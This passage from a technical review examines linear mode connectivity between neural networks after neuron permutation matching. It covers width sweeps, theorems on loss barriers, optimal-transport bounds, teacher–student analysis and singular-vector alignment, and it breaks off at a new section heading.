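Sharma and colleagues found good evidence for the simultaneous form. They trained two standard-width VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10, matched them at the end of training, and applied the same permutation to saved copies from earlier in training. The error barrier was between 3 and 8 percentage points at every stage, compared with about 70 for fully trained networks before matching. They call such networks "essentially" connected, meaning that matching greatly lowers the barrier but need not bring it to zero.

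They did vary the width when they looked for strong connectivity:

1. Train three networks, A, B and C, from different seeds.
2. Match A to C, and separately match B to C.
3. Measure the barrier between the reordered A and the reordered B, which have never been matched to each other.

If the networks were strongly connected and the matching found the right reorderings, this barrier would be about as low as after matching A to B directly. In both VGG-16 and ResNet-20, the indirect barrier fell as the networks got wider, but it stayed well above the direct one even in the widest networks Sharma and colleagues tested. The downward trend is consistent with their conjecture that very wide networks are strongly connected.

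A rough calculation suggests why matching A and B through C works so much worse than matching them directly. Jordan and colleagues found that the outputs of matched neurons typically have a correlation of only about 0.4. If a neuron in A and a neuron in B each have a correlation of 0.4 with the same neuron in C, and whatever they don't share with C is unrelated, their correlation with each other is only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Direct matching can look for pairs with a higher correlation.

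Sharma and colleagues also counted how often the direct and indirect permutations sent a neuron to the same position. The two permutations were not similar, and they did not become more similar as width increased. So the indirect barrier fell even though the matching did not converge on a single correct pairing. This may be because wide networks have many different pairings that work almost equally well.

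Connecting several networks may depend more on how their permutations are found than on their width. Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity between Multiple Models modulo Permutation Symmetries*, found that methods designed for two networks can fail to bring several into the same low-loss region. The straight-through estimator adjusts the permutation to lower the merged model's loss, and they extended it to several networks at once. The merged model then had nearly the same test loss as the originals, and the loss barriers between all pairs of reordered networks were small.

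That is better evidence for strong connectivity than the three-network test, because every pair was connected under one set of reorderings. The barriers were small but not zero. Ito, Yamada and Kumagai also found that the loss surface around the merged model became flatter as they added networks, and concluded that this flattening makes connectivity among several networks more likely. This result is about the number of networks, so it doesn't show how the barrier among several networks changes with width.

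### The shape of the line between matched networks

The loss barrier measures only the worst point on the line between two networks, but Kiss and colleagues studied the best points. They found that test accuracy rises a short way along the line from either network, then falls towards the midpoint. They called this a Brief Unexpected Mid-Interpolation Peak (BUMP).

The table shows the average change in test accuracy, in percentage points, for ResNet-20 networks of different widths after a small fixed step from one network towards the other. The step size for each width was chosen using training data.

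| Width | CIFAR-10, matched | CIFAR-10, as trained | CIFAR-100, matched | CIFAR-100, as trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | +0.05 | −0.04 | +0.20 | +0.09 |
| 8× | +0.12 | −0.04 | +0.23 | −0.04 |
| 16× | +0.18 | −0.07 | +0.32 | −0.01 |

The gain for matched networks grew with width from 4× to 16×. On CIFAR-10 it was negligible at 1× and 2×, where the barrier stays large even after matching, and smaller at 32× than at 16×. The gain therefore doesn't always grow as the barrier falls.

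The gains are tiny, but Kiss and colleagues showed that they depend on moving in the direction of the matched network. Moving from A towards a random point at the same distance gave no gain at any width, and neither did moving towards a copy of the matched network with about half of its weights reflected to the opposite side of A's.

The step does not seem to transfer B's own answers to A, though. At 16×, it corrected about 60 of A's errors on the 10,000 test images and introduced about 40 new ones. B classified about 41 of the corrected images correctly, but an unrelated third network did so for about 39. Kiss and colleagues suggest that B mainly acts as an informative perturbation that sharpens A's decisions.

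Loss and accuracy at the midpoint are only partial evidence for a zero barrier. Two pairs of networks can both have a barrier of zero at the midpoint, while the loss peaks near the ends of one line and stays flat along the other. Ainsworth and colleagues noticed a related problem in perceptrons trained on CIFAR-10, where some points on the line had lower loss than either network but the barrier was still positive.

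### What the width sweeps cannot separate

The effect of width on merging is well documented, but the width sweeps are consistent with at least three explanations for it. *Harmony in Diversity* nevertheless describes the effect as "already well understood".

One possible explanation for why wider networks merge more easily is that they have more permutations to choose from. Each neuron in A has more candidates in B, so its best partner should be closer. But each neuron also has more incoming weights, which makes a close match harder to find. Zhan and colleagues proved that in two-layer networks the barrier after matching goes to zero as width grows, so good permutations exist there. But Brown and colleagues found that the agreement between paired neurons in ResNet-20 stayed nearly constant while the barrier fell, so having more candidates did not produce noticeably better matches in that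 experiment.

Another explanation is that wider networks are easier to train. This observation led Ainsworth and colleagues to ask whether they are also easier to connect. Higher accuracy alone is unlikely to explain the falling barrier, since ResNet-20 gained only one percentage point between 4× and 16× width. But training also affects the barrier in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. When Sharma and colleagues trained VGG-16 with a peak learning rate of 0.001 and no warm-up (a short initial period in which the learning rate rises), neither weight matching nor activation matching could connect the networks. Activation matching succeeded when they used a peak rate of 0.1, one pass of warm-up and no weight decay.

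The choice of optimiser also affects the barrier. Sonthalia and colleagues measured a barrier of 0.38 between matched ResNet-18 networks trained with SGD on CIFAR-10, and 1.37 between networks trained with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. All the networks had the same width and a training loss of 0.001. Widening a network while keeping the training recipe fixed may also change how well the recipe suits it, and a sweep over width alone can't separate the two effects.

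The remaining explanation is that wide networks end training with solutions that average well however their neurons are ordered. Testing this requires measuring the barrier with and without matching at every width. Ainsworth and colleagues' width curves show only the barrier after matching, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the permutation. Ito and colleagues, in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, found that widening alone can be enough for LMC under temperature calibration, so matching may have contributed little in the widest networks.

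## What has been proved about width and connectivity

Under stated assumptions, several theorems prove that the barrier must fall as width grows, whereas a width sweep can only show that it falls in one architecture over one range of widths. Most of these theorems concern curved paths, a weaker kind of connection than straight lines. The straight-line theorems cover only networks with one hidden layer, or deeper networks whose neurons have independent random weights, and all of them connect networks after matching.

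### Theorems about curved paths

A sublevel set contains every setting of the weights whose loss is at or below a chosen level, such as 0.1. It is connected if any two networks in it can be joined by a path along which the loss never rises above that level. In 2019 Nguyen proved that in deep networks with piecewise-linear activations, every sublevel set of the training loss is connected once the network is wide enough, where the required width depends on the number of training examples. A 2021 theorem by Şimşek and colleagues requires only one extra neuron per layer, but it covers only networks with zero loss.

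Shevchenko and Mondelli proved in 2020 that two-layer networks (one hidden layer) trained with SGD become more dropout stable as they get wider. A network is dropout stable if deleting a random share of its neurons and scaling up the rest hardly changes its output. Kuditipudi and colleagues had shown that a low-loss path made of several straight pieces joins any two dropout-stable networks. Roughly, the deleted neurons are spare, so we can rebuild the other network in their places and then shift gradually from one to the other. The barrier along this path therefore goes to zero as the networks get wider.

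Penalties on the weights change which solutions are best, so they can also change how those solutions are connected. *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ₂-regularization on the loss landscape* (2026) proves that, for two-layer ReLU networks with a penalty on the squared size of the weights, the set of best solutions is connected whenever the width exceeds a positive threshold. This threshold can change with width if the strength of the penalty does.

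Baturin (2026), in *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives a rate at which the barrier falls along curved paths. The networks have one hidden ReLU layer without biases. Each neuron's incoming weight vector has length at most 1, and the loss includes a penalty on the absolute size of the outgoing weights. The path uses spare neurons, like the path between the two networks that compute |x|:

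1. Lengthen the incoming weights of every active neuron to length 1 and shrink its outgoing weight to compensate. The output stays the same and the penalty falls.
2. In a wide layer, some neurons must point in nearly the same direction. Move the outgoing weights of these near-duplicates onto one of them, which leaves the others idle and raises the loss only slightly.
3. Set up a small network that does the task well in the idle neurons. Fade from the old network to the small one by changing only the outgoing weights. The loss can't bulge in between, because it is convex in those weights.
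4. Do the same starting from the other network. Both routes end at the same small network, so together they join A to B.

Let m be the width and d the number of inputs. If d is at least 2, the barrier between networks at a fixed loss level above the best achievable loss shrinks at least as fast as m^(−1/(d−1)). Close to the best achievable loss, the guaranteed rate is slower, m^(−1/(d+1)). With 11 inputs, halving the first bound takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many neurons. With one input, a neuron can point in only two directions, and the barrier is exactly zero with four or more neurons.

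None of these theorems guarantees a straight path with low loss, and in practice straight paths can be much worse than curved ones. Baturin trained small networks with one, two or four inputs and compared curved and straight paths for 720 pairs of networks with at least 16 hidden neurons. Loss along the better of two curved paths never rose more than 0.000017 above the chosen level, while loss along the straight paths rose by a median of 0.048. Baturin left the neurons in their original order, and matching them first might have lowered the straight-path figure.

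### Straight lines between random networks

Entezari and colleagues supported their conjecture with what they describe as a preliminary theorem about two untrained networks, each with one hidden layer and independent random weights drawn uniformly from suitably scaled ranges. With high probability, B's neurons can be reordered so that every network on the line outputs nearly the weighted average of A's and B's outputs. The error shrinks at least as fast as m^(−1/(2d+4)), apart from constant factors.

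A small difference between the merged network's output and the average of the two networks' outputs gives a small loss barrier, because common losses are convex in the output, meaning the loss of an average of two outputs is at most the average of their losses. Suppose the right answer is 0, the two networks output 1 and 3, and the loss is squared error. Their average output is 2, with a loss of 4, while the average of their losses is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. If the merged network outputs exactly the average, its loss is at most the average of the two losses, so any barrier must come from the difference between its output and the average output.

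The guaranteed error shrinks extremely slowly with width. With five inputs (d = 5), 2d + 4 is 14, so halving it takes 2¹⁴ = 16,384 times as many neurons. The networks are also untrained, so merging them is of no practical use. Entezari and colleagues suggested that the result could extend to networks whose weights stay close to their starting values throughout training.

### Matching as a transport problem

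*Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (Ferbach, Goujaud and colleagues, 2024) improved the rate and extended the result to trained two-layer networks and to deeper random ones. Optimal transport is the study of how to move one pile of material into the shape of another with the least total effort. Each neuron can be treated as a point whose coordinates are its incoming weights, so a layer of m neurons with d inputs is a cloud of m points in d-dimensional space. Reordering the neurons relabels the points without moving them.

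The argument for one hidden layer runs as follows:

1. Suppose that every neuron in A and in B is an independent draw from one distribution. The two layers are then two samples of the same thing.
2. Pair each point of A with a point of B so that the average squared distance between partners is as small as possible. This is weight matching for a single layer. The square root of the smallest average is the Wasserstein distance between the two clouds.
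3. As m grows, both clouds fill the same regions more densely, so the Wasserstein distance goes to zero.
4. Partners with nearly equal weights have averages that are nearly equal to both. Every network on the line therefore has nearly the same hidden outputs.
5. The outgoing weights move in a straight line from A's to B's, and the hidden outputs barely change, so the network's output also moves in nearly a straight line. Convexity then limits the loss.

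For example, networks A and B might each have one input and three neurons, with weights 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 in A and 0.8, 0.2 and 0.4 in B. Pairing the neurons in the order listed leaves partners 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5 apart. The best pairing matches 0.1 with 0.2, 0.5 with 0.4 and 0.9 with 0.8, which leaves all partners 0.1 apart. With 300 neurons per network spread over the same range, the gaps under the best pairing would be much smaller.

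### How the required width depends on dimension

The Wasserstein distance between two samples shrinks quickly with sample size in few dimensions and very slowly in many. If each sample has m points spread evenly through a d-dimensional unit cube, each point's share of the volume is 1/m, the volume of a small cube with sides of length m^(−1/d). A point's partner in the other sample is typically about that far away, so halving the distance takes 2^d times as many points. The best pairing of two random samples follows the same rule when d is above 4. Ferbach and colleagues require at least five inputs, a technical condition that they say could be relaxed.

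The table shows how many times wider a layer must be to halve the guaranteed error under each theorem.

| Inputs | Ferbach and colleagues, 2^d | Entezari and colleagues, 2^(2d+4) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 16,384 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 million |
| 20 | 1 million | 18 trillion |
| 784 (an MNIST image) | 10²³⁶ | 10⁴⁷³ |

A better permutation can't improve the exponent when the layers' neurons are independent draws from a distribution with bounded density. Ferbach and colleagues proved that, even under the best permutation, the expected squared difference between two such layers' outputs shrinks no faster than m^(−2/d). That corresponds to m^(−1/d) for the difference itself, the same rate as before.

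The lower bound applies to how closely the two layers agree, not to the loss barrier, so two networks whose neurons agree poorly might still merge well.

### Two-layer networks trained with SGD

The argument depends on the neurons being independent draws from one distribution. Random starting weights meet this condition, but training couples the neurons, because each neuron's update depends on the network's output, and all the other neurons contribute to that output. Ferbach and colleagues address this by using the mean field regime, a mathematical limit for very wide networks trained in very small steps. In this regime, the output is the average of the neurons' contributions, so no single neuron affects it much. Each neuron's update depends on the overall distribution of weights in the layer, and the neurons evolve almost independently.

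Ferbach and colleagues studied two such networks that start from independent random weights drawn from the same distribution and train separately with SGD for the same length of time. They proved that, for any error tolerance and any probability of failure, if the networks are wide enough and the training steps small enough, some permutation keeps the output all along the line within the tolerance of the weighted average of the two networks' outputs. Widening the networks can therefore make the squared-error barrier as small as we like.

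The theorem has four main conditions:

- The activation function must be bounded, as the sigmoid is. This rules out ReLU, although Ferbach and colleagues mention that a weaker condition would do.
- The inputs and the starting weights must lie within a bounded range.
- The largest permitted training step depends on the width, so a wider network may need smaller steps.
- Both networks must train for the same length of time, which we fix before choosing the width.

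The result holds at any training time, whether or not the networks have learned the task by then, because the proof uses only the similarity of the two clouds. In this setting, two networks connect because the same process produced both of them.

### Deeper networks with independent neurons

Depth makes the dimension problem worse. A neuron in the second hidden layer has one incoming weight for each neuron in the first, so its weight vector has as many dimensions as the first layer has neurons. Widening the first layer therefore makes that layer's neurons easier to match but makes the second layer's neurons harder to match.

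Ferbach and colleagues solve part of this problem by grouping neurons with nearly equal outputs, of which there are many when the first layer is much wider than it needs to be. A neuron in the next layer then depends, to a good approximation, only on its total weight on each group. The relevant dimension is therefore the number of groups, which doesn't have to grow with the width. Without this step, the theorem could not cover networks whose hidden layers all have the same width.

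The required width still grows very quickly from layer to layer. For an error tolerance ε, each layer needs roughly (1/ε)^k neurons, where k is the number of groups in the layer before it. With five inputs and ε = 1/2, and ignoring constants, the first hidden layer needs 2⁵ = 32 neurons, the second needs 2³², or about 4.3 billion, and the third needs about 2 to the power of 4.3 billion. Ferbach and colleagues acknowledge that these widths look excessive compared with those of real networks.

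This version of the theorem allows ReLU, but it assumes independent Gaussian weights, or weights from other distributions without heavy tails. Trained deep networks are not known to satisfy that assumption. Ferbach and colleagues note that in Ainsworth and colleagues' experiments, untrained networks were not linearly connected and the barrier disappeared only after enough SGD steps. This does not contradict the theorem, since those networks were far narrower than it requires. But it means that training helps networks connect in a way that the theorem for random weights does not account for.

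An experiment by Benzing and colleagues also suggests that training plays a role. They trained two networks from different random starting weights, found a permutation that made the trained networks similar, and applied it to the untrained starting weights. The average of the two untrained networks performed above chance. The permutation in the theorem would not do this, because it makes the merged network output the average of two random networks' outputs, which should be no better than guessing.

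### When the weights occupy few dimensions

Close matches need fewer neurons than the number of inputs suggests if the weight vectors lie close to a lower-dimensional subspace. If that subspace has k dimensions, the distance between matched neurons shrinks at about m^(−1/k). For 20 inputs and k = 5, halving the distance then takes 32 times as many neurons instead of about a million times as many. Ferbach and colleagues suggest that training may concentrate the weights in this way as the network learns a limited number of features.

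The weight matrices of real layers usually have full rank, so the theorem doesn't require the weights to lie exactly in a subspace and allows some spread in the remaining directions. Let η be, roughly, the size of that spread relative to the spread within the k main directions. The fast rate holds up to about η^(−k) neurons. At that width, the distance between matched neurons is about the size of the spread in the remaining directions, and adding neurons reduces it only at the slow rate. With η = 0.1 and k = 5, the fast rate ends at about 100,000 neurons.

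In deep networks, the relevant dimension of each layer becomes a fraction e of the number of groups in the layer before. With 25 inputs, e = 0.2 and ε = 1/2, and again ignoring constants, the first hidden layer needs 2⁵ = 32 neurons, the second about 84 and the third about 120,000. Without the low-dimensional assumption, the first layer alone would need 2²⁵, or about 34 million. The constants matter, however, because they grow without bound as e approaches zero. If k stayed the same in every layer, the required width would not compound, but proving this takes a further assumption about how much each layer amplifies its inputs.

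Ferbach and colleagues tested the link between dimension and merging on MNIST. They trained perceptrons with three hidden layers of 512 neurons, using learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.1 and four runs. They then matched pairs of networks in three ways:

- ordinary weight matching
- a new form of weight matching, which counts a difference in weights only to the extent that it changes the sums the neurons receive on real data
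- activation matching

The new method ignores weight differences that don't affect how neurons behave on the data. For example, if a pixel is black in every image, two neurons can have very different weights on it and still behave identically. The method consistently did better than ordinary weight matching across the learning rates, but unlike weight matching, it needs data.

For each method, they also measured the approximate dimension of the points being matched, defined as (tr S)²/tr(S²), where S is the points' covariance matrix and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Points with equal variance in ten directions have an approximate dimension of 10. Points with variances of 4, 1 and 1 in three directions have an approximate dimension of 6²/18 = 2, because most of the variance is in one direction.

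Merging worked worse where the approximate dimension was higher, as the theory predicts. The relation was less clear at the highest learning rate, but even there the dimension fell for ordinary weight matching, which improved, and rose for the other two methods, which got worse. Experiments with Adam gave less clear results, which Ferbach and colleagues did not report. The test is indirect evidence for the theory, since changing the learning rate alters much more than the dimension of the weights. It also used a single width, so it did not measure how the width needed for merging depends on dimension.

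### A student network learning from a teacher

Zhan and colleagues avoided the dimension problem by choosing a task whose perfect solutions have a known form. A fixed "teacher" network with M ReLU neurons produces the labels, and a "student" network with m ReLU neurons learns to reproduce them. The teacher's neurons point in M perpendicular directions, every outgoing weight is 1, and the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. If the student has at least as many neurons as the teacher, all its zero-loss solutions have the same structure:

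- Each student neuron points in exactly the direction of one teacher neuron, or has only zero weights.
- For each teacher neuron, the lengths of the student neurons that point in its direction add up to 1.

Two students can therefore differ in how many neurons they assign to each teacher neuron, and no reordering can remove that difference. Take a teacher with the two neurons (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two students with three neurons each:

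- A has (0.6, 0), (0.4, 0) and (0, 1).
- B has (1, 0), (0, 0.7) and (0, 0.3).

The best matching pairs neuron (0.6, 0) with (1, 0) and (0, 1) with (0, 0.7), leaving (0.4, 0) to pair with (0, 0.3). Averaging that last pair gives (0.2, 0.15), which points in neither of the teacher's directions. On the input (0.6, −0.8), the teacher and both students output 0.6. The merged student outputs only 0.48, with 0.8 × 0.6 from its first neuron and nothing from the other two.

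Zhan and colleagues counted how many neurons can find a partner with the same direction. They assumed that each student has at least one neuron for each teacher neuron and that every additional neuron is equally likely to take any of the M directions. For a large teacher, the expected share of neurons with a partner is 1 − √(t(1 − t)/π), where t = M/m. The formula gives these values:

| Student's width relative to the teacher's | Neurons with a matching partner |
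|---|---|
| 1× | 100% |
| 2× | 72% |
| 4× | 76% |
| 10× | 83% |
| 100× | 94% |

When students have the same width as the teacher, each has one neuron per direction, so two students can be matched perfectly. Adding neurons at first creates mismatches, because the two students assign their extra neurons differently. Matching is worst at twice the teacher's width. At larger widths the random differences even out, just as the share of heads settles near half over many coin tosses.

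The barrier follows the same pattern. In simulations with a teacher of M = 6 neurons, the barrier after matching peaked at m = 2M = 12 and then fell towards zero. Zhan and colleagues also simulated students narrower than the teacher. Such a student can learn only some of the teacher's neurons, and two students tend to learn different ones, which leaves a barrier that matching can't remove. This barrier shrinks to zero as m rises to M. Over the full range of widths, the barrier therefore falls, rises and falls again, a form of double descent.

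In the teacher–student task, the barrier is zero at the width where the student can just fit the teacher, and it peaks at twice that width. Entezari and colleagues also saw the barrier rise and then fall, but their peak came at about the width where networks could just fit their training data. Zhan and colleagues offer their result as an explanation of this earlier peak, but it can't explain where that peak occurs without a way to translate real data into a number of teacher neurons.

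For large widths, the barrier after matching provably shrinks at least as fast as 1/√m, so halving this bound takes four times as many neurons, whatever the number of inputs. The square root comes from random variation in how many neurons point in each direction. A student's m neurons are spread over M directions, with about m/M in each, and random counts of that size differ by around √(m/M). The unmatched share is therefore proportional to 1/√m. The unmatched neurons also get shorter as the student widens, because the lengths in each direction must add up to 1 and the longest neurons are matched first.

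The result does not depend on the number of inputs because the neurons can point in only M directions. In the transport picture, the cloud lies on M rays instead of filling a d-dimensional space, so matching depends mostly on how many points lie on each ray. This is an extreme case of the low-dimensional weights that improved the bound of Ferbach and colleagues. The result requires a teacher with perpendicular neurons and a student that reproduces it perfectly, and a network trained on photographs is not guaranteed to meet these conditions. The proof also treats the matched share of the total length as equal in every direction, which is an approximation.

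In the simulations, the best permutation cut the barrier to as little as about 1% of its unmatched value, and it helped more when the teacher had more neurons. Zhan and colleagues also trained four-layer perceptrons on MNIST with widths from 15 to 100. As width increased, the barrier after matching again rose and then fell, and matching helped very little at width 25, near the peak. Without matching, the barrier stayed large at every width.

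### Learning rate and sparsity

The assumption that neurons are spread evenly across directions holds when the learning rate is small. With a large learning rate, Zhan and colleagues found that gradient descent drives some student neurons to zero, so the solutions become sparse. They measured sparsity with the PQ index, which is 0 when all the entries of a list are equal and rises as the total concentrates in fewer entries. The version they used gives 0.75 for a list of four numbers with only one nonzero entry.

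Some neurons abruptly became zero once the learning rate passed a threshold, which happened in one set of runs at the highest rate, 2. Below the threshold, the learning rate had little effect and no neurons were zero. Sparsity also rose with width when the learning rate was high. Zhan and colleagues don't know why large learning rates have this effect.

Sparsity makes matching easier because zero neurons pair perfectly with each other, leaving fewer active neurons to match. This may be why the barrier between wide students trained with SGD was slightly lower than the barrier between solutions that Zhan and colleagues sampled at random. The benefit may not carry over to other architectures, since Benzing and colleagues found that a larger learning rate raised the barrier after matching in convolutional networks.

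### From these settings to trained deep networks

No theorem covered here proves that two deep networks trained on real data become linearly connected as they get wider. Any such theorem must use some property of training, because width alone is not enough. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that in multi-layer regression networks with activations such as leaky ReLU, the barrier between two perfect solutions can be arbitrarily large. Under additional assumptions, this holds even after permuting the neurons.

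Because of the scaling symmetry, two networks that compute the same function can have an arbitrarily large barrier between them, even after permutation. Consider a network with one hidden ReLU neuron, incoming weight u and outgoing weight v. It multiplies positive inputs by uv, so it copies them whenever u and v are positive and uv = 1. Let A have the weights (1, 1) and B the weights (100, 0.01). Their midpoint is (50.5, 0.505), which multiplies positive inputs by about 25.5 instead of 1. Increasing B's incoming weight while keeping uv = 1 raises the barrier without limit, and permutation can't lower it because there is only one neuron.

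Entezari and colleagues leave out this symmetry because SGD tends to find balanced solutions. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* also suggests that SGD reaches only a small part of the set of perfect solutions, and notes that other optimisers have found less connected solutions. This limit on what SGD reaches would reconcile the negative result with the experiments, but it is still a conjecture.

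For deep networks, the missing step is to show that neurons remain roughly independent after training. Ferbach and colleagues call their assumption of independent weights central and leave the multi-layer case to future work. They expect approximate independence to be a more realistic condition. Zhan and colleagues also leave the effect of depth open.

The mechanism in the proofs may also differ from the one in real networks. Ferbach et al. and Zhan et al. show that wider networks merge because paired neurons become more alike or because unmatched neurons matter less. That doesn't fit the nearly constant agreement that Brown et al. measured in ResNet-20. A theorem based on pairing neurons also can't explain why the very wide networks of Ito et al. merge without any permutation.

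## Effective rank and the alignment of singular vectors

The proofs for wide two-layer networks rely on matched neurons becoming nearly identical. But in trained deep networks, weight matching can bring the loss barrier close to zero while leaving the two sets of weights almost as far apart as before. In *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024) argue that this happens because matching aligns only the few singular vectors of each weight matrix that largely determine the layer's output. In wider networks, these vectors make up a smaller share of the total, which should make them easier to align.

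### Networks that merge but stay far apart

Ito and colleagues trained VGG-11 at 4× width and ResNet-20 at 16× width on CIFAR-10, and perceptrons with three hidden layers of 512 neurons on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They applied weight matching to pairs of networks trained from different seeds, averaged the weights of each pair, and recomputed the batch normalisation statistics of the convolutional networks. The table gives averages over five pairs, with the loss barrier measured at the midpoint.

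| Network | Distance before matching | Distance after | Reduction | Predicted barrier | Measured barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 800 | 746 | 6.6% | 2.96 | 0.035 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 711 | 661 | 7.0% | 7.52 | 0.167 |
| Perceptron, Fashion-MNIST | 122 | 100 | 17.9% | 0.93 | −0.183 |
| Perceptron, MNIST | 81 | 65 | 20.3% | 0.04 | −0.033 |

The predicted barrier comes from a Taylor approximation, which uses the slope and curvature of the loss at the two trained networks to estimate the loss between them. If the slope is zero at both networks, the predicted barrier at the midpoint is one eighth of the squared distance times the average curvature along the line. Cutting the distance by 7 per cent lowers the predicted barrier by only about 13 per cent if the curvature stays the same. For VGG-11, the predicted barrier is more than 80 times the measured one.

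The approximation is accurate only for nearby networks, so its failure means the matched networks are still far apart. Zhou and colleagues proved in 2023 that networks are linearly connected if matching brings their weights close enough together, and argued that this is why weight matching works. The distance that remains after matching counts against their explanation.

The merged models were somewhat worse than their small loss barriers suggest. In another set of runs, merged VGG-11 networks had loss barriers below 0.1 but were about eight percentage points less accurate than the originals. The merged Fashion-MNIST perceptrons had a lower loss than the originals but were about two points less accurate. Averaging probably makes some confident wrong answers less confident, which lowers the loss without correcting them.

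### Singular values and singular vectors

The explanation depends on the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into separate input directions, each with its own output direction and strength. Take a layer with two inputs and two neurons, whose weight matrix A has the rows (8, 0.6) and (6, −0.8):

- The input (1, 0) produces the output (8, 6), which has length 10.
- The input (0, 1) produces the output (0.6, −0.8), which has length 1.

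The two inputs are perpendicular, and so are the two outputs. The singular values of A are therefore 10 and 1. The strong direction has the input vector (1, 0) and the output vector (0.8, 0.6), which is (8, 6) scaled to length 1. The weak direction has the input vector (0, 1) and the output vector (0.6, −0.8). In general, any weight matrix W can be written as

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where each s is a singular value, each v an input vector (a "right singular vector") and each u an output vector (a "left singular vector").

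Reordering a layer's neurons shuffles the entries of every u, and reordering the previous layer's neurons shuffles the entries of every v. Shuffling preserves the lengths of these vectors and the angles between them, so the singular values stay the same. For example, swapping the two neurons of A turns its strong output vector into (0.6, 0.8) but leaves the singular values at 10 and 1.

If two trained networks had different singular values, no permutation could make them match. Ito and colleagues compared ten networks trained from different seeds and found nearly identical singular values in the hidden layers. Those of the output layers differed by roughly a constant factor, which changes the size of a classifier's scores but not their order, much like temperature calibration. The important differences between the networks are therefore in their singular vectors, which permutations can change.

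### Why weight matching lines up the strong directions

Minimising the distance between two networks' weights amounts to maximising the sum of the products of corresponding weights. Ito and colleagues put the singular value decompositions of both matrices into that sum and showed that weight matching maximises

Σ sᵢᴬ sⱼᴮ (uᵢᴬ · Puⱼᴮ)(vᵢᴬ · Qvⱼᴮ)

over all layers and all pairs of directions i and j. Here P reorders the layer's neurons and Q reorders those of the previous layer. The dot products are 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Two directions of strength 10 can add up to 100 to the sum, while two of strength 1 can add at most 1.

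This can make weight matching worsen the alignment of a weak direction to improve that of a strong one. Let a second network's layer B have the rows (6, 0.8) and (8, −0.6). It has the same strengths and input vectors as A, but its output vectors are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6).

- In the existing order, both pairs of output vectors have a dot product of 0.96, so the total is 100 × 0.96 + 1 × 0.96 = 96.96.
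- With B's neurons swapped, the strong output vectors are identical and the weak ones are exactly opposite, so the total is 100 − 1 = 99.

Weight matching therefore swaps the neurons. The merged layer has rows (8, 0) and (6, 0), so it keeps the strong direction at full strength and loses the weak one completely.

A permutation can nearly align one pair of long vectors by sorting their entries into the same order, if the entries are similarly distributed. But the same permutation also applies to every other pair in the layer and to the next layer's weights, so it can't align them all.

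The formula doesn't guarantee that the strong directions dominate, because a thousand weak pairs could together contribute more than a few strong ones. Only measurements on real networks can show whether matching aligns the strong directions.

### Measuring the alignment

Ito and colleagues measured alignment with a score R, which adds up the same products of dot products without the strengths and divides by the number of singular values. R is 1 if all the singular vectors of two networks coincide and about 0 if they are unrelated. A threshold γ restricts the score to directions whose singular value is at least γ times the largest one in the network. In the example above, the swap gives R = (1 − 1)/2 = 0 when all directions count, but R = 1 when γ = 0.3 and only the strong direction counts.

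Before matching, R was almost zero in every network. Matching raised R more at γ = 0.3 than at γ = 0, so strong directions lined up better than weak ones. But the alignment was far from complete, since even at γ = 0.3, R reached only about 0.2 in VGG-11 and ResNet-20.

The alignment between each merged model and its originals was higher, exceeding 0.8 for the perceptrons at γ = 0.3. Without a threshold, matching made no difference to this score. A merged model contains half of each original whether or not the neurons match, so it will always have some similarity to them. Matching mainly preserves the strong directions, which would otherwise partly cancel.

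Losing the weak directions does little harm if a layer's inputs rarely use them. Given (1, 0.1), layer A outputs (8.06, 5.92) and the merged layer outputs (8, 6). But given (0, 1), A outputs (0.6, −0.8) and the merged layer outputs (0, 0). Ito and colleagues built a similar example with two 3 × 3 matrices that share only their strongest direction. The distance between the matrices is about three-quarters of the length of either one, yet they give the same output for any input along that direction.

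Real networks mostly meet this condition. The inputs to the hidden layers had larger dot products with the strong input vectors than with the weak ones. Zhou and colleagues had also suggested that merging works because the inputs to hidden layers vary in only a few directions. Ito and colleagues reply that this is not enough, because matching must also align these directions.

Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, tested how much the strong directions matter by deleting half of the singular values from every weight matrix except the last. They did this for an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recogniser and a language model. Without further training, networks that kept the stronger half performed almost as well as the full networks, and much better than networks that kept the weaker half. This is good evidence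 that the strong directions account for most of what a network does, though the experiment did not involve merging.

### What changes as networks widen

For VGG-11 and ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, Ito and colleagues found that three measurements changed with width:

1. The share of relatively large singular values fell.
2. The inputs to hidden layers lined up more closely with the strong input vectors.
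3. After weight matching, R at γ = 0.3 rose.

They conclude that wider networks are easier to merge because matching has to align a smaller fraction of directions, and those directions matter more.

The decline in rank is relative to width. Ito and colleagues divided every singular value by the largest one in the network, sorted the results, and plotted them against their position in the list, from 0 for the first to 1 for the last. In wider networks, large values made up a smaller share of the list, but there were not necessarily fewer of them. For example, if a layer of 512 neurons has 50 large singular values and a layer of 2,048 neurons has 100, the share falls from about 10 to 5 per cent while the number doubles. The share can also fall because the largest singular value alone grows.

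A falling share of strong directions does not guarantee better matching. In the optimal-transport bound for weights that occupy k dimensions, the distance between matched neurons scales as m^(−1/k) for width m. Going from 512 neurons with k = 50 to 2,048 with k = 100 would halve k/m but raise this factor from 0.88 to 0.93. The bound is pessimistic and real networks may do better, but it suggests that the absolute number of strong directions matters too.

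Without a threshold, R fell as width increased, even after matching. So matching improved alignment only in the strong directions and did not make wide networks more alike overall. This may explain why the distance between matched networks stays large.

These results are harder to reconcile with the nearly constant agreement between paired neurons that Brown and colleagues measured in ResNet-20. If wider networks had better-aligned strong directions, and their inputs lay more along those directions, paired neurons' outputs should agree more. The two studies used different measures and training recipes, so they may not conflict, but neither explains the other's result.

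### A case where alignment was not enough

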